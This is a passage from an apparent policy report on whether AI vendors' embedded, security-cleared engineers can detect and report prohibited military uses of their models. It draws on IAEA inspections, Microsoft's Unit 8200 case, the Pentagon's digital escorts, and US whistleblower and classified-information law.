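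Iran told member states that it had no solid guarantee that the United States, which sits on the Agency's Board, would not use inspectors' findings for further attacks. The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that no technical obstacle prevented the visits and accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Iran's fear is understandable, since Israel and the United States had bombed sites that the Agency used to inspect. But a state that had moved its uranium towards a weapon would make the same argument, and inspectors cannot tell the difference from outside the sites.

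A classified customer could object to monitoring on similar grounds. A log of what analysts ask a model could reveal targets and sources to a hostile intelligence service, and every additional reader increases the risk of a leak. A customer could raise this valid concern while also hiding a prohibited use.

Iran has faced few additional consequences for refusing. On 9 September 2026, more than a year after finding Iran non-compliant, the IAEA Board voted to report it to the Security Council. The four Western governments said the delay was meant to give Iran time to comply (UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026)). The vote was 23 to 3, with Russia and China opposed, and both can veto action by the Council (Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026)). The UN's earlier sanctions had already resumed in 2025, so the Council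 had less left to threaten.

### Zaporizhzhia

Russian forces seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in southern Ukraine in March 2022. IAEA experts arrived that September, and the agency has kept a team there since. The team's main tasks are to monitor the plant's safety and check whether either side is using it for military purposes. Like resident inspectors, its members live close to the site they monitor, but the Russian forces control which areas they can enter.

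The Russian occupiers of the Zaporizhzhia plant have kept inspectors out of some areas for long periods. In December 2023 the plant cancelled a visit to the reactor roofs because of "security concerns". The team had seen only three of the six roofs by then and had not entered the north-western part of any turbine hall since mid-October, according to Ukrinform's *Russians prevent IAEA experts from accessing reactor rooftops at Zaporizhzhia NPP*. In 2024 the IAEA reported that armed troops were blocking access to the western parts of the turbine halls (Ukrinform's *IAEA reports presence of Russian armed troops, military equipment at Zaporizhzhia*). In August 2025 the team was still asking to see a new dam that helps supply the plant's cooling water, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russians deny IAEA access to newly built dam near Zaporizhzhia*.

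The host also controls when experts arrive and leave. In early 2023, a new IAEA team at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant took over more than three weeks late (Interfax-Ukraine's *IAEA head announces rotation of agency's mission to ZNPP*). A customer could similarly delay a vendor's rotation by taking months to approve the next engineer's clearance or entry.

The team has still learned things that nobody could have learned from Vienna. Its members watched tests of the plant's diesel generators and confirmed that those tested would work, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA experts see tests of generators at Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant*. The plant needs the generators whenever it loses all outside power, as it did again on 8 August 2026. Russia and Ukraine both have reason to want working generators, so a host is likely to cooperate with this kind of task. Vendor engineers would probably also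 see most where the customer wants help.

Partial access can make a host look more open than it is. When an interviewer suggested that the experts were seeing a "Potemkin village", a false front built for visitors, Grossi disagreed. He acknowledged that Russia did not always give the team the access it needed, but said he reported this publicly, according to NikVesti. Readers of the Agency's updates can therefore see which areas the experts could not visit and for how long.

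Vendor engineers could not publish the name of a compartment that had turned them away, but their company might negotiate the right to publish figures such as how many access requests its monitors made each quarter and how many the customer refused. These figures would reveal little about operations and make it harder for the vendor to present a few cooperative offices as representative of the whole customer.

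### What inspectors could count and what refusal cost

The cases differ in whether inspectors were looking for something physical they could count, and in what the host stood to lose by keeping them out.

| Case | What inspectors had to find | Could they count it? | What the host lost by refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq before 1991 | Missing declared material | Yes, but the secret programme was outside the count | Little; inspectors rarely asked to go elsewhere |
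| Iraq after 1991 | Weapons equipment and material | Yes, once they located it | Relief from sanctions, and some protection from attack |
| North Korea | Undeclared plutonium | Partly, through samples | Aid and diplomatic relations, which it was willing to risk |
| Votkinsk | Banned missiles leaving a factory | Yes | Possibly its own monitors in Utah and the treaty |
| Iran since 2025 | Enriched uranium and centrifuges | Yes, until access ended | Little beyond existing sanctions and the threat of more strikes |
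| Zaporizhzhia | Military use and safety faults | Partly; weapons are countable, safety is a judgement | Mostly reputation |

The inspections at Votkinsk worked best, and they had both advantages. Relations between the superpowers were also improving quickly, which may have mattered as much as the design of the inspections. Iran's case shows that having a countable object to inspect is not enough, because the International Atomic Energy Agency had measured Iran's uranium to a tenth of a kilogram and then lost track of it.

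AI use is harder to monitor on both points. A prohibited use can look exactly like a lawful one, as with the phone-location search, so a monitor can't find violations by counting queries. Taking plutonium leaves a shortage in the accounts, but a customer can copy a table of phone records, or the model's weights if it holds them, without leaving one.

A contract could forbid anyone to connect the model to a bulk database of phone locations unless a lawyer's approval is on file. A monitor could then count the connections and the approvals without reading what analysts ask, much as American inspectors at Votkinsk measured railcars without entering the factory. Such a rule would block or delay some lawful searches, because it would apply regardless of the analyst's purpose. The INF Treaty similarly banned a whole class of missile, even if the owner meant it only for defence. The Pentagon would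 have to give up some of the flexibility that "all lawful uses" is meant to preserve, and an analyst could still misuse an approved connection.

The Pentagon would also lose little by refusing access. OpenAI's published terms contain no penalty for turning an engineer away, and seven other companies have agreements for classified networks. If the Soviet Union obstructed American inspectors, the United States could threaten the Soviet post at Magna in return, but the vendor has no equivalent. It could make technical support or new versions of the model depend on access for its monitors. Withholding these would affect military units that rely on the model sooner than a threat to end the contract would, but it would also use the product as leverage over the military, which is what the Pentagon accused Anthropic of doing.

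## Case reports of technology companies' staff serving military customers

Unlike international inspectors, who are backed by a treaty or a government, a technology company's staff have only a contract to rely on. In the best-documented case, Microsoft's engineers worked closely with an Israeli intelligence unit for years, and the company eventually cut off some of the unit's services. Other cases involve contractors who guarded Pentagon data for Microsoft and Anthropic's attempts to find out how the US military had used Claude.

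### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unit 8200 intercepts calls and messages for the Israeli army, much as the NSA does for the United States. In late 2021 its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, to discuss moving the unit's data to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft engineers then worked with the unit to build a separate area of Azure for it, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew outlet Local Call. An internal Microsoft document described the contact as daily. Some of the engineers had served in Unit 8200, which an intelligence source said made the work "much easier".

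Microsoft's staff also worked with many other parts of the Israeli military. Between October 2023 and June 2024, the defence ministry bought 19,000 hours of engineering support for $10 million, according to +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft*. That is about what 13 full-time engineers would work in that time. An intelligence officer recalled Azure staff visiting an army base before the war to discuss building a system for monitoring Palestinians. Microsoft employees with security clearance had to approve and oversee the cloud services in a secret unit in the prime minister's office.

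Microsoft's terms forbid customers from using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. After press reports and employee protests, the company reviewed its work for the Israeli military and hired an outside firm to help. Microsoft (2025) announced in May that the reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees, read documents and found no evidence that Israel's defense ministry had broken the terms. The company added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did in clouds run by other companies.

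On 6 August 2025, the three news outlets reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft ran these servers itself, so the two limits it had described in May did not explain why it had missed the recordings. Leaked documents suggested that 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, were in the Netherlands that July, though the reporters could not tell how much belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the stored calls to help plan deadly airstrikes in Gaza, while several sources said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

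Microsoft replied that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians and that its work with the unit was on cybersecurity. The Israeli army said Microsoft had not worked with it on storing or processing data. On 15 August Microsoft announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling.

Microsoft cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit in Israel's defense ministry on 25 September, according to *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a message to employees from Brad Smith, the company's president. The reviewers had found evidence for "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. Neither Microsoft nor its lawyers opened the ministry's files, so the company did not confirm what was stored there.

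### Who detected the use, and why staff did not report it

Reporters detected the use with help from 11 sources in Microsoft and Israeli intelligence and from leaked Microsoft documents. Smith thanked the Guardian and acknowledged that some of its sources outside Microsoft "had information we could not access" because of the company's promises to protect customers' privacy. The sources inside Microsoft evidently knew enough to help the reporters, but it is unclear from the published accounts whether any of them had first warned the company.

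The engineers may not have known what the recordings were. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that the unit was not supposed to tell executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary exactly what it was storing. But the executives did learn that the files were audio and that the unit had run out of space for them. "You don't have to be a genius to figure it out," the source said. The source is anonymous and was inferring what other people understood, and Microsoft denies that it knew. Still, an intelligence unit that needs to store millions of hours of audio has probably been recording a great many people.

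Some employees may have known and kept quiet. The August report led senior executives to worry that staff in Israel had concealed information from the first review, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft launches investigation into alleged Israeli military surveillance using Azure*. Investigators also examined whether Israeli employees felt divided loyalties between Microsoft and the military, according to Guardian reporting cited in The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026). Microsoft has published no finding that anyone lied. An engineer who had served in the unit and believed its recordings prevented attacks might have thought there was nothing to report.

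A less damning explanation is secrecy law. An employee with an Israeli security clearance may have had no legal way to tell American managers what the unit was doing. Microsoft has since promised to look at how it manages clearances in certain countries and to make sure employees understand the requirements. This suggests that the clearances had caused some difficulty, but the company has not said what.

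The company also had money at stake, because in 2023 it expected the partnership with Unit 8200 to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. Any of these pressures could also affect an American engineer who has a clearance and a military background and whose employer wants the Pentagon's business.

Other Microsoft employees did object, including an engineer who interrupted Nadella's speech at a conference in May 2025. Headquarters responded by ordering a review. But the first review depended on interviews, and the employees who knew most about Unit 8200 had the strongest reasons to say little. Investigators at Peach Bottom had the same problem when they asked guards about sleeping on duty.

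The second review relied on Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Much of this material must already have existed in May, so the company could have found evidence of the storage without a newspaper's reporting if it had known what to look for.

A vendor could use the same method on its own classified service by checking which offices suddenly buy far more storage or computing time. This would work for a project that transcribes millions of calls, but it would probably miss the phone-location search, because a table of several million rows fits on a memory stick. The check would also be harder on an air-gapped network, and about a third of the Israeli military's purchases described in the January 2025 documents were for air-gapped systems.

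Embedded monitors would be asked to look for prohibited uses, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone had asked Microsoft's engineers to do so. The case is therefore good evidence that placing engineers with a customer does not by itself produce reports, but weaker evidence about engineers who have that task and a safe way to carry it out.

### What Microsoft changed in 2026

In May 2026 the head of Microsoft Israel, Alon Haimovich, left after headquarters investigated the subsidiary's work with the defence ministry. The Decoder reported that he was stepping down, while The New Arab's *Microsoft sacks head of Israeli branch over Israeli army's use of Azure* (2026) called his departure a dismissal. Both relied on the Israeli business newspaper Globes. JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office's defense ties* reported that several managers in the subsidiary's government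 division also left.

Microsoft finished its inquiry on 4 June, Davies and Abraham (2026) reported in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*. In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company said the factual findings had not changed since September. It did not mention the departures. Microsoft promised closer checks before it signs national security contracts and further reviews when a project or the political situation changes. It had also added a section to its internal reporting site where employees can raise concerns, anonymously if they wish, about how the company develops or deploys its technology.

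Microsoft cut off some of the ministry's services nearly four years after Sariel met Nadella, but only seven weeks after the Guardian's report. Once Microsoft was willing to act, it could act quickly because it ran the servers. It gave the ministry a chance to show that it had kept to the terms of use, and kept supplying other services. OpenAI could try a similar partial cut-off on servers it controls, which would be less drastic than ending its contract.

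But the surveillance may have continued elsewhere. Microsoft cited press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud. The Pentagon could also change providers.

### Digital escorts at the Pentagon

Microsoft also used cleared workers to protect the Pentagon's data from Microsoft's own engineers. The Pentagon requires anyone who handles its sensitive data to be a US citizen, national or permanent resident, but Microsoft relied on engineers in China and elsewhere to maintain its cloud. In July 2025, the news organisation ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had worked around this rule for nearly a decade by having "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances, supervise the foreign engineers online. Staffing companies supplied many of the escorts.

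The escort met the engineer by video call, heard a short description of the job and pasted the engineer's commands into the government system. The systems held sensitive but unclassified data, including material that directly supported military operations. An escort who suspected something malicious could end the session and file a report.

The escorts had better access than an embedded monitor is ever likely to get. They saw every command in their sessions, and the engineer's commands ran only when an escort entered them. In terms of the five steps, they could see the activity, had it in front of them and could stop it at once, but they often lacked the skill to recognise an attack. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said that if a program called "fix_servers.sh" actually did something harmful, the escorts "would have no idea". One escort said: "We're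 trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell".

In January 2025, Insight Global advertised an escort job with pay starting at $18 an hour. The main requirement was a secret clearance, and technical skills were only preferred, although federal guidelines for maintenance staff already called for escorts to be both cleared and technically qualified. Insight Global said it assessed candidates' technical ability and trained them.

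Microsoft said it used automated code checks and a separate approval process in addition to the escorts. A former vice president said that these and other controls, such as activity logs, left "minimal" risk. No public evidence shows that an engineer used the arrangement to attack the government. But the lack of reports from the escorts is weak evidence that no attack occurred, because many of them could not have recognised one.

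Some people recognised that the system itself was weak. The escort who spoke to ProPublica had warned Microsoft repeatedly over several years, and said the company had thanked them each time. Tom Schiller, a former Insight Global contractor, complained to a Pentagon hotline and to members of Congress in 2024. An inspector general's office interviewed him under oath, decided it was a matter for management, and closed the case that August. The practice ended only after the press reported it.

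The Pentagon had approved the arrangement without fully understanding it. ProPublica later reported that Microsoft's February 2025 security plan said screened operators would escort unscreened workers, but did not mention that these workers could be foreigners abroad. Microsoft also paid Kratos, the outside assessor that checked such plans, much as the Gujarat plants paid their own auditors. A former Microsoft employee said the company was "paying for the outcome you want", which Kratos vehemently denied.

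Hegseth called the practice a "breach of trust" and ordered a third-party audit of the escort programme, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon terminates use of China-based engineers to support cloud systems*. ProPublica reported that new Pentagon rules require escorts to be "technically qualified" in the system they are guarding, and require companies to log the commands that foreign engineers have escorts run. The Pentagon thus accepted, when its own data was at risk, that monitors need technical skill as well as a clearance.

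An AI company's engineers would have the opposite skills gap. They would probably understand a suspicious program but might know little about surveillance law or what an intelligence unit normally does. A "technically qualified" embedded monitor would therefore need training in intelligence law or a cleared lawyer to ask.

Vendor engineers would also need to know what their own company forbids. Shoker argued in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* that these policies are vague, change often and leave executives room to decide later. Shoker led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years and often commented on its military policies before leaving in 2025. One example was a Pentagon trial that used OpenAI's models in developing drone swarms. The models turned spoken orders into digital instructions, and the company said this use had to comply with its policy.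 Compliance depended on whether a tool for giving orders to armed drones counts as part of a weapon. An engineer at a military headquarters could hardly apply the policy with confidence if a specialist inside OpenAI found it open to several readings.

### The question about the Maduro raid

On 3 January 2026, US special operations forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Wall Street Journal reported that they had used Claude in the operation through Palantir's software. Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* says that an Anthropic executive asked Palantir whether this was true, which alarmed the Pentagon. The following month, a senior official told Axios that Hegseth was "close" to cutting ties with Anthropic and would make it "pay a price for forcing our hand".

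The two sides disagree about what the question meant. The Pentagon said the executive had raised concerns about the raid. According to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, Anthropic denied this and disputed that it had meant to signal disapproval of any particular operation. The government later used the question as part of its case against Anthropic in court.

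Nothing in these reports suggests that the raid crossed either of Anthropic's red lines. That helps explain the Pentagon's reaction, because officials could see the question as a supplier second-guessing a lawful operation. They told Axios that arguing with the company over individual uses, before or after the fact, was unworkable.

But Anthropic could not tell whether its terms allowed a use without knowing what the use was, and asking Palantir was one of the few ways to find out. Before the lawsuits, people familiar with the matter gave Axios conflicting accounts of whether the company could see enough to check for itself. Anthropic later stated in sworn evidence that it could not read military users' prompts, which supports those who doubted that it could.

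Anthropic and the Pentagon were already arguing over contract terms before the raid, so the raid cannot explain the whole dispute. The Pentagon might have excluded the company even if nobody had asked about Maduro, but other vendors can still see that asking such questions carries a risk.

An engineer on site might manage this more quietly than an executive, because a question to an analyst at the next desk is less likely to reach the defence secretary. But if the analyst's answer worried the engineer, the company would eventually have to raise the matter with someone senior, who could easily work out where the information came from.

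Routine questions would carry less risk. A contract could require every office that uses the model to answer the same short list of questions each quarter, including whether it had connected the model to bulk data on Americans. An office would then have no reason to treat a question as an accusation, though it could still give a false answer.

### Amodei and the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, an American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Claude in its bombing campaign, including for "target identification". According to The Intercept, Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei in June whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in the strike, and he said he did not know.

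More than three months after the strike, the head of Anthropic could not say whether Claude had played any part in it. Microsoft could at least consult its own records of what a customer had bought and stored. His answer is not evidence that Claude chose the target or that anyone broke Anthropic's terms. Anthropic bans fully autonomous weapons, but the ban may not cover software that suggests targets for a person to approve.

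Amodei could have given the same answer even if a cleared employee had known more, because need-to-know applies inside a company too. Someone who learned about the strike while supporting a military office might have been unable to tell the chief executive. The sworn evidence makes it more likely, however, that nobody at Anthropic could see how the military was using Claude.

### Hiring between the Pentagon and OpenAI

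A company can try to understand a secretive customer by hiring its former staff. Dan Driscoll resigned as Army secretary in September 2026 and joined OpenAI two months later as senior counselor for national security modernization (Rogelberg, 2026, *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*). He will advise governments and companies on using AI for security. OpenAI did not describe the job as enforcing its limits on military use.

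The headline of Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives that responsibility to another former official, previously deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defence. The article itself calls Zier OpenAI's lead for national security strategic initiatives, while LCWINS's *Caroline Zier*, a biography from a professional network, calls her deputy lead for national security policy. Neither gives the date she joined OpenAI, so she may have joined before 2026. Her titles suggest that she influences the company's policy, but they do not show that she decides whether a particular use breaks the contract.

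Other senior staff have similar backgrounds. Katrina Mulligan, who publicly defended the Pentagon agreement, worked for nearly 20 years at the Defense Department, the Justice Department and the National Security Council, according to UCLA School of Law's *Katrina Mulligan '07 on artificial intelligence and the future of national security* (2026). Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and also joined its safety and security committee, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Former NSA chief revolves through OpenAI's door*.

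This experience could improve monitoring. A former defence official may know which office approves a search of Americans' records and how to recognise a genuine approval, which an ordinary engineer would not. Pentagon lawyers may also be more willing to discuss a suspected breach with someone they have worked with. Former officials do not necessarily defer to their old employer. Driscoll, for example, left after reported clashes with Hegseth over promotions and military modernisation.

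The same people may also share the customer's outlook, which is one way capture happens. Someone who spent years relying on secret legal opinions may accept another without asking to read it. Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, told Rogelberg that OpenAI hires senior officials to strengthen its relationship and business with the government. The Israeli case gives some reason for concern because the engineers who had served in Unit 8200 made the partnership easier and, as far as anyone has reported, did not raise an alarm. But these engineers were building a system, and nobody has shown that any of OpenAI's former officials has excused a prohibited use.

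OpenAI could get much of the benefit and reduce the risk by letting former officials explain how the Pentagon works while other cleared staff decide whether a use breaks the terms. At least some of the staff who decide should be people who have never worked for the customer.

### The lack of a public success

None of these cases includes a vendor engineer who noticed a prohibited use and got it stopped, and neither the released contract papers nor the court records describe one.

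The nearest example is Microsoft's emergency help to the Israeli government after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The company said the help was meant to assist in rescuing hostages, and that it approved some requests and refused others. It apparently kept the customer despite refusing these requests during a war. But Microsoft has not said what it refused, why, or who made the decision. The government also had to ask for the help, so nobody at Microsoft needed to detect anything.

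An engineer who caught misuse might leave no public trace, because any record would probably be secret and the company would have reason to stay silent to protect its relationship with the customer. OpenAI's amendment for classified networks also dates only from February 2026, so its engineers have had little more than nine months to catch anything.

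## What a cleared engineer may report, to whom, and with what protection

An engineer who recognises a prohibited use has to tell somebody who can stop it, which in most jobs would be the engineer's manager. On a classified network, describing an analyst's request to a manager without a clearance may be a crime, and the executives who would decide whether to confront the Pentagon may also lack clearance.

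### What the engineer has promised to keep secret

Before getting access to classified information, an engineer signs the U.S. government's *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement* (Standard Form 312). Signers promise not to reveal classified information to anyone unless they have officially verified that the government allows that person to receive it, or have written permission from the responsible agency. If they are unsure whether something is classified, they must check with an authorised official before repeating it to an outsider. The promise lasts for life unless the government releases them in writing.

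An engineer who discloses classified information without authorization can lose the clearance and the job, and may be committing a crime. Section 798 of title 18 of the U.S. Code punishes disclosing classified information about communications intelligence (intercepting messages and learning from them) with up to ten years in prison. Location records bought from a data broker may fall outside that section because nobody intercepted them. But section 793, part of the Espionage Act, covers national defence information more broadly and has the same maximum sentence. Neither section makes an exception for people who expose wrongdoing.

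The federal rules for cleared contractors (32 CFR part 117) also apply need-to-know within the company. Under the section *Safeguarding classified information* (eCFR), a company may share classified information with its cleared employees only if they need it for work essential to the contract, so a cleared colleague on another project doesn't qualify.

Suppose the engineer who saw the phone-location search calls an uncleared vice president and describes the forty addresses in Ohio. Under eCFR's *Reporting requirements*, the company must immediately investigate the suspected leak. If the company confirms the leak, it must report it to the agency that oversees its clearance, and the final report must name the person responsible and describe any discipline. If the company works on a government site, the head of that site also gets the report, so the customer would learn who had talked about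 the search.

### Two laws against retaliation

Under section 4701 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, a defence contractor may not dismiss, demote or otherwise punish employees for telling certain people about what they reasonably believe is a violation of law related to a Pentagon contract. The same protection covers reports of abuse of authority, gross waste or mismanagement, and a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety.

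An engineer who suffers a reprisal has three years to complain to the Pentagon's inspector general. The inspector general normally has 180 days to investigate, and the agency's head then has 30 days to decide. If the agency denies a remedy, or 210 days pass without a decision, the engineer can sue the employer before a jury.

Section 4701 does not apply to intelligence agencies. It also excludes reports by an intelligence contractor's staff about an intelligence agency's activities, or about anything they discovered while working for one. For six agencies, including the DIA and the NSA, section 3234 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community*, applies instead. Congress extended it to contractors' staff in 2018. It protects reports of any violation of federal law, and of mismanagement even if it is not gross. But it leaves enforcement to the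 president and does not itself give the engineer a right to sue.

Some engineers may have no protection under either law. The intelligence branches of the Army and Navy belong to the intelligence community, so section 4701 excludes them. Section 3234 does not name them and covers them only if the president has determined that intelligence is their main function.

Both laws also protect reports of lawbreaking more clearly than reports of a broken contract. OpenAI's ban on surveillance refers to the Fourth Amendment and FISA, so an engineer who reasonably thought the Ohio search violated either would have a good claim to protection. If the search was lawful but broke the company's terms, the engineer would probably have to report it as an abuse of authority. Section 4701 defines that as an "arbitrary and capricious" use of authority that is inconsistent with the department's mission or the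 successful performance of a contract. Many breaches of a vendor's terms would not fit this definition.

### Asking the customer's supervisor

The engineer can report a search most quickly to the analyst's supervisor, who works in the same building and probably knows what the analyst is doing. The supervisor also has the right clearance, so the engineer can describe the search in full. If a lawyer approved the search, the supervisor may be able to produce the approval within minutes. If the analyst is tracing a former partner, the supervisor can stop the search the same day and will probably be grateful for the warning.

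This works badly if the supervisor ordered the search, because the supervisor can then move it to an office that no vendor engineer visits.

The engineer may also have less protection than expected. Section 4701 covers reports to Pentagon employees who oversee or manage the contract, and the head of an analysis unit may do neither. An engineer who wanted protection would also have to tell the official in charge of the contract. At the DIA or the NSA, section 3234 also covers reports to an agency supervisor responsible for the subject of the report.

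### Telling a cleared manager at the vendor

The engineer could instead go to a secure room and tell a cleared manager at the AI company. Both laws protect reports to contractor employees responsible for dealing with such problems. Reporting this way might take a day if a secure room or telephone is available.

Every cleared company has at least one person who could take such a report. eCFR's *Procedures* requires a senior management official, who must hold a clearance and remain "fully informed of the facility's classified operations". But if the contract describes the engineer's job only as technical support, the Pentagon could argue that nobody at the company has a need to know what analysts search for. The company could avoid this by having the contract list the review of suspected prohibited uses as one of the company's tasks and name the managers who will do it.

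The manager could raise the search with the Pentagon and, if OpenAI controls its safety stack as fully as it says, might be able to have a classifier adjusted. Suspending service to one office would be harder, because the manager would probably need approval from executives, possibly including the chief executive, without being able to tell them why.

The rules allow a company to exclude some executives from classified information instead of having them cleared. Its board must then declare that the excluded executive is not in a position to adversely affect the company's classified work. An excluded executive could therefore hardly decide to interrupt that work.

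The company would also have trouble getting outside legal advice. The safeguarding rules require it to get the agency's permission before sharing classified information with lawyers hired only for a court case, and allow it to give such information to a court only on the government's instructions. A vendor that sued over a breach would need the customer's cooperation to describe the breach.

### Going to an inspector general

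The Pentagon's inspector general has investigators with security clearances and secure ways to receive a complaint, so the engineer can tell them everything. The investigators can ask the unit for its records and interview the analyst, which no vendor has a right to do. Both laws protect the engineer for making the report.

An inspector general can investigate and recommend changes but can't order a unit to stop a search. The 180-day limit in section 4701 applies to complaints about retaliation, not to the handling of the original problem. The defence secretary can block an investigation that would need access to certain secrets, including intelligence matters, but must explain the decision to Congress. An inspector general's office can also close a case without acting, as one did after the complaint about Microsoft's digital escorts.

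The contractor rules also mention government hotlines that staff can use "without fear of reprisal". These are for security problems, such as a document left on a desk. An improper search by an analyst cleared to see the data may not be a security problem.

### Going to the intelligence committees

The House and Senate each have an intelligence committee whose members and cleared staff can receive classified information in secure rooms. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gives intelligence agencies' employees and contractors a way to report complaints to these committees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections* (2019).

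The complaint must raise an "urgent concern", such as a serious violation of law in an intelligence activity. The engineer takes it to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. If it does, the head of the agency has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not pass it on, the engineer can contact the committees directly, but must first tell the agency and follow its directions for doing so securely.

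The process can therefore take three weeks, and by then an analyst will have finished sorting a table of phone records. It can also stall. In 2019 an intelligence official filed a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general found it credible, but the acting director of national intelligence did not send it to the committees within the required seven days. They received it about three weeks late, after a public dispute.

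The 1998 act did little to protect whistleblowers because it "was limited to specifying a process", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections In Brief*. Protection from retaliation came later, and section 3234 now covers lawful disclosures to the committees and their members. An engineer at a combatant command, which is not an intelligence agency, would usually rely on section 4701, which protects reports to any member of Congress. Section 4701 does not specify how to pass on classified details, so the engineer would still need a secure and authorised way to do it.

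The committees can hold hearings, demand records and cut a programme's budget, but they can't stop a search immediately. President Trump recently made it riskier for companies to help them. An executive order of 20 November 2026 requires contractors to tell the White House about requests from Congress and to follow White House instructions on what to withhold (Will, 2026, *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*). Companies that disobey could lose their contracts or be barred from new ones.

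The order concerns requests to companies, and its effect on an engineer who volunteers information is less clear. But a committee that wanted to check the engineer's story would probably ask the vendor for records, and the vendor would then have to alert the White House. Tillipman told Will that the order was "clearly unconstitutional". She also pointed out that whistleblower law does not protect a company that loses a contract for answering Congress.

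### Secrecy forms that leave out these rights

Standard Form 312 states that it does not override the right to report wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general. Federal law requires such a statement in government secrecy agreements, as the Department of Veterans Affairs' *Protecting Whistleblowers with Access to Classified Information* explains. A separate provision, summarised by PolicyRisk, requires secrecy forms for private staff in intelligence work to let them report lawbreaking to Congress or an authorised official.

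Agencies do not always comply. A watchdog found that the NSA's non-disclosure agreements lacked provisions on whistleblower rights (Wagner, 2026). The omission doesn't remove those rights, but an engineer who has read only the agreement may not know they exist.

### Mark Klein and the press

Both retaliation laws list the people an engineer may report to, and neither list includes journalists. A cleared engineer who gave a reporter the details of the Ohio search would risk prison. Mark Klein, the best-known technician to expose secret surveillance through the press, was in a different legal position because he had no clearance.

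Klein worked for AT&T in San Francisco. In 2003 he moved to a building on Folsom Street that contained a locked room, 641A, which only a technician cleared by the NSA could enter. Klein looked after internet equipment on another floor. The equipment's wiring documents showed that a device called a splitter was copying the light signals in AT&T's internet cables and sending the copy to the locked room, so he could work out what the room was for without seeing what happened inside.

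Klein retired in 2004 and kept some of the documents. In December 2005 The New York Times reported that the NSA was monitoring Americans' international communications without warrants. Klein then took his documents to reporters and to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group that was preparing to sue AT&T. The Los Angeles Times decided not to publish his story, but The New York Times reported it in April 2006.

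Klein became the main witness in the lawsuit, *Hepting v. AT&T*. The government asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it would reveal state secrets, and in July 2006 a judge refused. In 2007 Klein went to Washington to argue against a proposal to give the phone companies immunity from such lawsuits. Congress passed it in July 2008, in an act that also gave much of the surveillance a new legal basis. The judge dismissed *Hepting* in 2009 because of the immunity, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2012. A second lawsuit, *Jewel v. NSA*, ended in 2022 without a final ruling on whether the surveillance was lawful.

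The government never prosecuted Klein, and his evidence showed the public in detail how the NSA reached the internet's main cables. But the reporting did not stop the surveillance, and Congress changed the law to allow much of it. Something similar could happen if an engineer exposed the use of AI to search purchased location data, because officials who wanted to continue could ask Congress for clearer permission.

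A vendor engineer would probably see more than Klein did, because a clearance might let them into the locked room. But to get that clearance, the engineer has to promise lifelong secrecy, which Klein had never done.

### When the customer ends an engineer's access

The Pentagon can remove an unwelcome engineer without asking the AI company to dismiss anyone. It can cancel the engineer's building pass, take their name off a compartment's access list, or decide that they no longer have a need to know. A reprisal can look like the ordinary end of a job, because an engineer who came to repair a slow database connection has no obvious reason to stay once it works.

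Section 4701 of the U.S. Code offers little help to an engineer who has been barred from the building. The head of the agency can order the contractor to reinstate the engineer with back pay, and can consider disciplining Pentagon officials, but the law doesn't provide for an order that lets the engineer back into the building. It also permits a reprisal if a Pentagon official with the authority to do so directly orders it and leaves the company no choice.

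Courts are reluctant to intervene in clearance decisions. The leading case is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan lost his job at a submarine base in Washington state after the Navy denied him a clearance, citing criminal convictions and a past drinking problem. He appealed to the board that hears federal employees' complaints. The Supreme Court ruled by five votes to three that the board could check whether the Navy had followed its procedures, but not whether denying the clearance was a good decision.

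The Court reasoned that the agency that would suffer the damage should judge whether a person might leak secrets. This is usually sensible, because a judge knows less than the Navy about the risks on a submarine base. But an official can also use this power to punish an engineer, who will have trouble getting an outsider to examine the reasons.

The Supreme Court has said that the president's control over access to classified information comes mainly from the Constitution and does not depend on Congress. But it has never directly decided how far Congress can limit that control, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2022).

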